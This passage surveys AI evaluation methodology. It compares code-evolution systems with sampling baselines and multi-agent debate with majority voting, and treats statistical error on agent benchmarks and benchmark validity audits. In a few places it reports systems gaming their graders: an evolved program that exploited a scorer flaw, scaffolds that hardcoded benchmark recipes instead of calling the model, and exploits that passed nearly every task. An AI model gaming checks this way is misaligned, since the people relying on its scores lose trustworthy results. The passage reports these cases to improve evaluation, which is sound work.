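The models in this experiment are long out of date, but the argument for reporting cost still applies. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30% with a million. If accuracy keeps rising as someone pays for more attempts, a leaderboard that reports only accuracy favors higher spending. They recommend plotting accuracy against cost. A company choosing a product needs the cost in dollars, but a researcher comparing methods may prefer a measure of computation, because prices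 fall over time and vary between providers.

### Random sampling against code evolution

Code evolution systems keep a collection of programs, ask a model to improve or combine them, and favour the ones that score well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compares such systems with two baselines. Independent sampling asks the model for a program from scratch each time and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling asks for programs in batches and shows the model a few programs from the previous batch with their scores. It picks these at random from the programs that ran successfully, so it doesn't favour good ones until it selects the final answer. On the mathematical problems, each batch had 20 programs, and the process restarted after ten batches.

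The elaborate systems were ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and AIDE, built for machine-learning competitions on Kaggle.

| Problems | Budget | Elaborate system | Independent sampling matched or beat it on | Sequential sampling matched or beat it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
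| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimisation problems from programming contests | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

All three methods found the same answer on two of the mathematical problems. On the rest, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three, so only sequential sampling kept up with ShinkaEvolve. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Both baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but mathematicians already knew of 592 and AlphaEvolve had reached 593. Beating ShinkaEvolve on this problem is therefore weak evidence that the baselines are good.

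Independent sampling also did badly on Kaggle, where it lost to AIDE in eight competitions. A first draft almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues gave both baselines a loop that debugs each program until it runs, which makes them less simple. Sequential sampling did much better than independent sampling, which suggests that seeing earlier programs helps on these tasks. The contest problems gave the clearest result in favour of the baselines. ShinkaEvolve may have wasted some of its 50 programs on small edits, or followed a poor early idea for too long, but the experiment didn't test either explanation. (A fourth experiment, on designing scaffolds, suffered from noisy scores.)

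ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, and another run could change the closer results. The mathematical comparison used only Gemini 2.5 models. The $20 budget is also small, though it is more than the roughly $12 that ShinkaEvolve's developers spent on circle packing. Gideoni and colleagues expect similar results with larger budgets. They cite Tsoukalas and colleagues, who found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

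### Expert hints and better formulations

The prompt can give a search system an advantage unrelated to its search method. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as varying the circle sizes, considering the corners and edges, and using a particular optimisation package. With these hints, ShinkaEvolve found the best packing its developers had reported in 3 of 3 runs. With a prompt that only described the problem, it did so in 1 of 3. Six runs are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but they show the risk of comparing a system that has hints with one that doesn't.

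Giving every method the same hints isn't necessarily fair either. Both baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with no hints, and the sum of the radii fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect the hints are meant to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. But independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples when given a routine that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres. For the main comparison, Gideoni and colleagues gave every method a prompt with as little expert knowledge as possible.

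The formulation of a problem can matter even more. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, asks for a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. Programs build the function from a few standard pieces and search for the best coefficients. AlphaEvolve had lowered the number from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight pieces instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

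Restricting a problem has the opposite effect. With the radius of each circle capped at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. A paper that introduces both a new search system and a better formulation therefore needs to run the old system, or plain sampling, on the new formulation too.

### What counts as an equal budget?

Researchers often compare search methods at equal numbers of generated programs. But an evolved program uses more tokens than one written from scratch, because the prompt has to include earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. An evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task, and an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. With equal numbers of programs,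 independent sampling therefore gets only about a sixth of the token budget.

When they matched tokens instead, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%. The goal of this problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Improving a good arrangement seems to keep producing gains for a long time on this problem.

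Oved and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how the budget is counted. Matching tokens reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%, and most of the leads were already small when the methods generated equal numbers of programs. The comparison also stops when the independent samples run out. By then sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget might favour evolution.

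Checking the winning programs made a bigger difference than changing the unit. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one evolved program scored five times as high as the best independent sample, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer failed to detect the omission. Among programs that scheduled all 300, evolution led by 2%. If a scorer has a fault, any method that keeps the highest of thousands of scores is likely to find it.

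Comparing methods at an equal budget shows only which is better at that budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same researchers, compared three evolutionary systems on a task about the cost of sending data between cloud servers. EvoX came last when each system had one run, but first when each had forty runs and kept its best result.

Some costs may fall outside the budget. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, describe an agent with a reported limit of five dollars per problem. The limit excludes the 85 rounds a stronger model spent improving the agent beforehand. Leaving out one-time costs is reasonable if people will use the agent on thousands of problems, but not if they only want to solve a few.

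*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for drawing conclusions from comparisons with unequal budgets. To claim that an elaborate method gains something, an evaluator needs a baseline with at least as large a budget. To reject the claim, the evaluator only needs a baseline that did as well with the same budget or a smaller one.

By this rule, *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) only partly supports evolution. It compares methods for writing programs that control mobile networks, allowing each method to generate 64 programs per run. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few samples. The study did not match the number of tokens, so evolution may have used more. But since prompting alone had nearly stopped improving, a few hundred more samples might not have closed the gap.

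### When does revision beat starting again?

Later studies suggest that showing the model an earlier program often helps, while more elaborate methods usually add little. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests one change to a form of repeated sampling in which every request asks the model to edit the same starting program. With the change, each request asks for an edit to the best program so far. On circle packing, this beat repeated sampling and slightly improved on the best published result. It also did best on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, but on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, no method was significantly better than the others.

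Beck and colleagues also removed the starting program and expert advice. This didn't affect results on circle packing but made them much worse on the minimum-overlap problem. They used a different model for each problem, so we can't tell whether these differences come from the problems or the models.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same simple method and adds the parts of more elaborate systems one at a time. It compares 30 search methods on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model responses. The most successful method edits the best program four-fifths of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. Its advantage over the simple method was no longer significant after correction for the number of methods tested. The complete version of OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of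 AlphaEvolve, performed worst.

Starting several methods at once and dropping the weakest at intervals worked better, raising the average score from 84.35% to 85.75% on the same budget. This works because a run's score halfway through predicts its final score well.

The best evidence that a structured method can beat random sampling comes from Xu and colleagues. They gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about four dollars, on each of 40 contest problems. A method could test its programs on five public cases and had to use those results to choose its submission. Hidden cases determined the score, so a method couldn't choose its submission using the cases it would be scored on.

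| Method | How it works | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | Writes a program, revises it up to five times, then starts again | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | Similar, but usually starts from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |
| Random-sample baseline | Writes every program from scratch | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | Evolves programs from an archive | 27 | 1402 |

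Independent refinement beat random sampling by 133 points even though it tested far fewer programs. At each revision, the model receives the program's scores, running time and error messages. When Xu and colleagues reduced this feedback to a total score and the number of valid cases, the model fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs on the next turn, down from 52%. The final scores also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

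ShinkaEvolve scored slightly below random sampling here, as it did on most of the contest problems in the earlier study. FlashEvolve's extra rules brought no measurable gain over independent refinement. So the advantage seems to come from revising programs in response to feedback.

It isn't clear how widely this holds. FlashEvolve led random sampling by 260 points on the ten problems its developers used to design it, but by only 67 on the other 30. On a second benchmark and on ten newer contests, its lead could have been due to chance. On the newer contests, independent refinement scored 73.2, slightly below random sampling's 75.2. The poor result for ShinkaEvolve also comes from the researchers' own adaptation, which may perform worse than the original.

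### Several agents or several samples?

The same question arises when several agents work together. In a debate, copies of a model answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. Developers often compare the result with a single answer from one model. But five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls, so part of any gain may come from having more answers to choose from.

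*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of debating from the effect of sampling more answers by taking a majority vote among the debaters' first answers, before they read each other's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged its results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%. Debating seems to add 4.5 points when compared with a single answer, but it scored about 3 points lower than the vote despite using more computation.

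Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies, five of which compared multi-agent systems with both a single answer and several independent samples. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat the samples. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were small enough to be due to chance. In the other 70 comparisons, the multi-agent system also beat the samples, although the samples didn't always have an equal budget. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so these proportions may not be typical of the field.

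A new experiment in the same paper counted tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, for three rounds. This takes 15 calls but uses as many tokens as about 22 independent samples, because the agents also have to read each other's messages. The debate was 1.5 points less accurate than a majority vote, with an interval for the difference from −6.5 to +3.5. Reading each other's answers also made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five debaters gave the same wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

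*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite on the same test. With roughly equal computation, debate beat majority voting by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which models read and combine one another's answers, beat it by 2.7. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting. One possible reason for the difference is that he used copies of a single small model, while different models make different mistakes and can correct one another. A vote among the same mixture of models would test whether communication adds anything beyond that variety.

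### When agents have different information

If every agent sees the same question and the same evidence, messages between them can't add new information. A message may still prompt useful thinking, but so may another sample. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested debate and two other multi-agent methods on six benchmarks where agents share all the information. None of the three methods beat a majority vote that used the same amount of computation on any benchmark.

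Communication helps more when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose a long row of zeros and ones is divided among several agents, who have to decide whether the total number of ones is even. No agent can tell from its own part, but each can report whether its part has an even number of ones, and together these reports give the answer. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that, given the same number of steps, a scheme based on majority voting needs vastly more agents than communication does to solve this problem without error.

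Real agents may fail to share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. The clues that all of them saw favoured a wrong candidate, and the clues that would have revealed the right one were divided among them. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, less often than guessing would (25%) and much less often than a single model that saw all the clues (92.5%). It would look effective if compared only with a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens, which succeeded 1.0% of the time. In a placebo version, the agents read messages about unrelated questions and succeeded 24.8% of the time, more often than in the real debate. The agents rarely passed on all their private clues. Irrelevant messages seem to have helped more because they made the agents less likely to stay with the wrong candidate.

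Dividing the work can succeed when the task requires more reading than one agent can do. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* tests this with DocSweep, where the answer is spread over more documents than any one agent can read. Agents that organised themselves often opened the same documents, but they still beat the majority vote. Groups with an organised division of the reading also exceeded pass@n, the score $n$ independent agents would get if one correct answer among them were enough. No way of choosing among independent samples can do better than pass@n, so the same number of samples could not have matched these groups.

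## When is a gain larger than luck?

A method can beat a fair baseline on an equal budget by chance. Agent benchmarks are small, and the same agent rarely gets the same score twice. An evaluator needs to know how much scores vary when nothing has improved before crediting a gain to a method.

Chance enters in two ways. The benchmark's makers might have chosen other tasks that suited the agent better or worse, and on a given task the agent may pass in one run and fail in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones and combines both kinds of chance in the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For $n$ tasks with $K$ runs each, it is

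$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}}$$

If $x_i$ is the agent's chance of passing task $i$, then $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance of $x_i$ across tasks, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average of $x_i(1-x_i)$. The two always add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true pass rate.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% and it attempts 50 tasks once each. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50}$, or about 7 percentage points, so 95% of such tests would give a score between roughly 46% and 74%. Fifty tasks is realistic, since the eight agent benchmarks in Ndzomga (2026), *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, have between 45 and 307 tasks. Most combinations of model and scaffold on the Princeton leaderboard also have only one run.

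### How much the same agent varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs. They ran each of 12 combinations of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

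Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model's output repeatable, never reduced the standard deviation. Small differences in how servers process requests can still change a word, which can then change what the model writes next. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

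If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference between two agents, the number of runs each agent needs is

$$R \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the experiment, the formula gives:

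| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These numbers apply to a benchmark with 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, the variance between runs is ten times as large, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 90 runs of each agent. Ndzomga reports that the median cost of one run of 50 SWE-bench tasks on the Princeton leaderboard is $163, so running two agents that many times would cost nearly $30,000.

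Even then, the evaluator would know only which agent is better on those 50 tasks, because the calculation leaves out the choice of tasks. One of Bjarnason's agents averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, but the standard error of a single run is about 2.1 points when it is used to estimate performance on SWE-bench-like tasks in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for the same omission. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

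Extra runs of the same tasks therefore reduce the error only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same task. If the same were true of the 50-task benchmark, five runs per task would cut the standard error from 6.9 points to 4.7, but no number of runs would bring it below 4.0. When the total number of attempts is fixed, it is usually better to use them on new tasks, which reduces the error from the choice of tasks as well as the error from variation between runs.

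### Running the same agent against itself

An evaluator can also measure chance by running an unchanged model through the full procedure twice. Any gain or loss between the two runs must be an artefact. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* with Qwen3-8B on 200 mathematics problems. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. When they sampled 128 answers per problem and used the share that were correct, it appeared to learn none and forget one.

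Luck can pass even a threshold that seems strict. In one evaluation, an untrained model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. In a second evaluation, the same model solved seven of them at least once. A study that counted those seven as new abilities would have credited training that never took place. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven. But when Xu and colleagues compared the untrained model with itself 110 times, that rule still gave a false gain on about 6% of the unsolved problems, so one such comparison is not always enough.

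Evaluating agents that keep memories between tasks requires repeating whole runs, because an early success or failure changes what the agent reads later. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran web agents three times with and without memory. On 180 WebArena tasks about a code-hosting site, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with the ReasoningBank memory method. Across WebArena, ReasoningBank's average gain was 1.5 points, which was not distinguishable from chance over three runs ($p = 0.23$).

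### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set helps both of them. A paired comparison makes use of this by looking at the difference on each task. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks. The more they agree about which tasks are hard, the smaller the error.

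Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 50 tasks, and A passes 30 while B passes 34. Their results differ on only 12 tasks, of which B alone passes eight and A alone passes four. The paired standard error of the 8-point difference is 6.8 points. If the agents had attempted different sets of tasks, the standard error would be 9.6 points.

With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer than the formula. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would happen 39% of the time. Even if B passed every task that A passed, it would need six more passes to fall below the usual 5% threshold. A gain of less than 12 points in a single run on 50 tasks therefore can't be statistically significant under this test.

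Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, with one run per task, the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. Someone who sees only a leaderboard can therefore estimate the paired standard error from a model's score and the number of tasks. For two models that score around 50% on the 164 problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference has to reach 11 points to pass the 5% threshold without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers to each problem.

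A leaderboard involves many comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, an evaluator who tests each pair at the 5% level would find 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by that number, so each pair here would need a $p$-value below 0.0033.

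### Related tasks count for less

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but benchmarks often include several bugs from one software project or several questions about one document. An agent that misunderstands the project may fail all of its tasks. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

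Here $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and $c$ runs over the groups. For a paired comparison, $s_i$ is the difference between the two agents' scores on task $i$.

If 50 tasks come in ten groups of five, and the agent passes or fails each group as a whole, the benchmark gives only as much information as ten separate tasks. At a 60% pass rate, the standard error is then 15.5 percentage points instead of 7. Real groups are rarely so uniform, but the effect can still be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

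Repeated runs of one task form a group too. Ten runs of 30 questions give 300 results, but an evaluator who treats them as 300 independent questions will understate the error.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a team tests ten variants of an agent on 50 tasks each and reports the best score. If every variant has a true pass rate of 60%, each score has a standard error of 6.9 points. Under a normal approximation, the highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 11 points, above the true rate. The team can therefore expect to report about 71% without having improved anything. With a hundred variants, the best score would be on average about 17 points too high.

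The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but they aren't when all the variants attempt the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all ten scores and gives no variant an advantage. If the variants have the same chance of passing each task, only the variation between runs determines which one scores highest. With two-thirds of the variance coming from runs, the winner would still score about 9 points above its true rate on those tasks.

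Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, include this in their formula for the expected overstatement:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K$$

$\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, excluding any error they all share. $h^2$ is the share of that variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If all candidates are equally good, $h^2$ is zero and the formula gives the same 11 points as before.

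In the main experiment, Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

An established prompt optimiser, GEPA, showed the same problem. With 16 validation questions from Banking77, a set of customers' banking queries, its validation scores implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the gain on held-out questions was 1.2 points. None of the stricter rules Hu and Tang tested for accepting a rewrite led to better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher, though some did better on isolated decisions.

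### Scaffolds chosen by luck

Only one experiment in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* had very noisy scores, and it shows how selection can make an automated search fail. The task was to design a scaffold that helps a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, a second elaborate system called ADAS, and independent sampling each proposed dozens of scaffolds, each of which could call the model up to ten times per question. The methods selected their best scaffolds by accuracy on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each question, and the researchers then tested those scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

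All the winners lost more than 10 points between the two years. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but a hand-written majority vote over five or ten answers lost only about 5 points. It also beat every automatically designed scaffold on those questions.

Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times. Their accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the accuracy measured during the search. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve on the test questions also disappeared.

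Reducing the standard deviation to half a point for every candidate would take an estimated 60 or more attempts per question, over 20 times the usual compute. The recommended alternative is an evaluation cascade, which tests all candidates with a few attempts and then re-tests only the most promising ones with more. Re-testing the top fifth takes about half as much compute as giving every candidate the longer test. The final choice should rest mainly on the new runs, because the first-round scores of the candidates that advanced are inflated. A cascade can also drop a good candidate that was unlucky in the first round.

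Independent sampling with a cascade found a scaffold that did better on the test questions than any found without a cascade. This brought the search up to about the level of a simple baseline, the majority vote over ten answers.

They also recommend comparing two methods by the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a single run of method A beats a single run of method B. If A wins $W$ of $N$ pairs of runs and ties in another $T$, the estimate is $(W + T/2)/N$. For ShinkaEvolve against independent sampling, it was 0.49, which is almost even. This measure can rank methods differently from the average. A scaffold that scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth averages 20.8%, slightly more than one that always scores 20%, but it loses 90% of the time. Someone who will run the scaffold only once may prefer the steady one. However, the measure doesn't account for the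 size of a win, so a method that leads by a tenth of a point in every pair of runs gets the maximum score of 1.

### Why selection calls for fresh tasks

Re-running the winner on the same tasks removes the luck of a good run, but the winner may also suit those tasks unusually well, which only tasks not used in the selection can reveal. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish which candidate looked best on the tasks used in the search from how well the chosen candidate will do on new ones, which is what users need to know. When new tasks are scarce, they repeatedly split a separate pool, using one part to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other to score them.

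A small set of fresh questions can correct the average exaggeration in reported gains but still be too imprecise to measure a small gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains that developers report. The set also stops being fresh once a team uses it to make choices, for example by revising the agent after a disappointing test score and testing again.

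### Errors that more runs leave in place

Random errors raise the score in some runs and lower it in others, so averaging over many runs reduces them. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias, because it shifts the score in the same direction every time. The no-op agent's 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks is an extreme example, with a standard deviation of zero between runs. A hundred runs would all give the same score, but they would be no evidence that the agent can do anything.

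| Source of error | More runs on the same tasks | More tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent varies between runs | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Choice of tasks | Stays | Shrinks |
| Reporting the best of many variants | Shrinks in part | Shrinks |
| Tasks that an idle agent passes | Stays | Stays |
| Leaked answers | Stays | Stays |

Selecting the best of many variants also biases the score upwards, but that bias comes from random error, so it shrinks as the test grows. The last two biases come from the tasks or the environment, and an evaluator has to repair the tasks or environment or measure the effect with a separate baseline. The same applies to a machine's memory limit if it restricts one agent more than another.

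Testing on held-out tasks doesn't help if they share a flaw with the tasks used to develop the scaffold. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a study of automatically evolved scaffolds, found the same flaw in the search, validation and test questions of the LiveMath benchmark, so a scaffold that exploits it can do well on all three. Some evolved scaffolds contained fixed recipes based on how a benchmark's tasks were built, and in the most extreme cases they no longer called the language model.

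The order of the tasks can also favour one method in every run, and repeating the runs in the same order won't reveal this. WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks, which can help an agent with memory. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points in that order became a loss of 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks.

A larger test can make a biased result more convincing. Suppose two agents are equally capable, but one of them finds leaked answers that add 2 points to its score. On 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a careful evaluator would call the result a tie. On 50,000 tasks with the same leak, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the same lead would look like very strong evidence that one agent is more capable.

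## Which checks belong in an evaluation report, and what do they miss?

More runs can't correct a faulty task or grader, so evaluators have to look for these faults directly. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist as a general guide for doing this and used it to audit ten benchmarks.

### A checklist with 43 items

The checklist has three parts. Ten items cover task validity, including whether the agent can access the answers and whether data left over from one task can affect the next. Twenty cover outcome validity, and most of these apply to only one kind of grader, such as unit tests or text matching. The last thirteen cover what developers report, including known flaws and statistical uncertainty.

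To build the checklist, Zhu and colleagues listed 78 benchmarks that had won academic awards or that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and narrowed these to 17 that test agents. They combined good practices from these benchmarks with published bug reports, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience. They then scored ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. They found validity flaws in most of the ten, and none met every reporting item.

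Two of the reporting items are to publish baseline results, one for a system without AI, such as human experts, and the other for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. The trivial-agent item came from experience with τ-bench. Two task-validity items are also relevant: providing an automatic reference solution, and investigating odd results in trial runs, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks. Several outcome-validity items cover guessing and listing every possible answer, and evaluators can test for these with a constant or exhaustive reply.

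A point on the checklist partly depends on what the reviewers thought to look for. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld the point for having no vulnerabilities in their implementation. About a year later, BenchJack's exploits passed nearly every task in both. Running an attack or a baseline therefore gives better evidence than reading the code and finding nothing wrong.

The checklist also includes estimating how much known flaws change the score, and the worked example for this item has a flaw of its own. It concerns BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, and reports that 11.65% of the answer keys in a sample of 500 tasks were wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong keys and $p_0$ the measured pass rate, the example estimates the true success rate as

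$$\mu = e + (1-2e)\,p_0$$

This assumes that a wrong key always reverses the verdict, but an agent can also fail a task with a wrong key by giving its own wrong answer. For a no-op agent, which passes no tasks, $p_0 = 0$ and the formula gives a true success rate of 11.65%.

### A card that limits the claim

In *The Double Measurement Confound*, Zhang and colleagues summarise their audits on a shorter form, the validity card. They mark each check as pass, fail or not probed, and a check that nobody ran never counts as a pass. The marks then determine the strongest claim that a score can support:

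| Result of the audit | What the score can support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader separates good work from bad, the model makes the decisions being tested, and runs repeat exactly | A claim about the model | ComtradeBench after both repairs |
| The grader is sound, but the scaffold is uncontrolled | A claim about the model and scaffold together | τ-bench |
| The grader checks only the form of the submission | A claim about how well the agent fills in its report | ComtradeBench as released |
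| The grader compares tool calls with a specification, and nobody has probed the scaffold | A claim that the calls fit the specification | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard |

The first check is whether a grader scores a correct submission above an empty one, an invented one and one padded with duplicates. For the function-calling leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues submitted one correct and four faulty tool calls for each of 400 tasks, and the grader classified all 2,000 correctly. But the grader never runs the calls, so a call it accepts might not work.

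A benchmark can pass a check on the card even if an agent that does nothing scores above zero. τ-bench passes the check for whether empty work earns credit, yet the same audit found that a no-op agent, which does nothing, passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks. (Zhu and colleagues counted seven.) The card covers only the shop tasks, and the no-op score is much higher on the airline tasks. Printing the no-op score next to the mark would be safer.

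### An order of work for a small team

The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The first two usually need no model calls, unless the grader is a model. They should also come first because every later comparison depends on the grader. A blinded arm, in the fourth row, is a run in which the evaluator hides one source of information, such as the observations or a project's later history.

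| Check | What to hold fixed | Alarming result | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op agent and reference solution | Tasks, environment, grader | The no-op agent passes a task that requires work, or the reference solution fails | The task, environment or grader is faulty. Passes on refusal tasks are expected, but belong in the report as a floor |
| Constant and forged submissions | Tasks, grader | A blank or invented answer scores about as well as a correct one | The grader doesn't check the content, so a pass is weak evidence that the agent did the work |
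| Random agent and scripted policy | Tasks, tools, limits, grader | Either scores close to the real agent | A high score doesn't require the claimed ability, though the real agent may still have it |
| Placebo and blinded arms | Model, scaffold, tasks, and the length and position of added text | Irrelevant text helps as much as the real text, or the score survives without the hidden information | The content of the text didn't cause the gain, or the agent can succeed without the information |
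| Swapped scaffolds | Models, tasks, machine and time limits | Two models change places by more than chance would explain | The ranking holds only for a particular scaffold |
| Budget-matched sampling | Model, tasks, total tokens, information available for choosing an answer | Independent samples do as well as the elaborate method | The method has no demonstrated advantage at that budget |

Evaluators should run the reference solution more than once. Buchanan and colleagues require it to pass reliably within the benchmark's resource limits, because if it passes only sometimes, the task will also fail some good agents.

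For the fifth check, the position paper by Zhang and colleagues recommends at least two models and two scaffolds, with everything else the same. Its own experiment used three of each on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per combination:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
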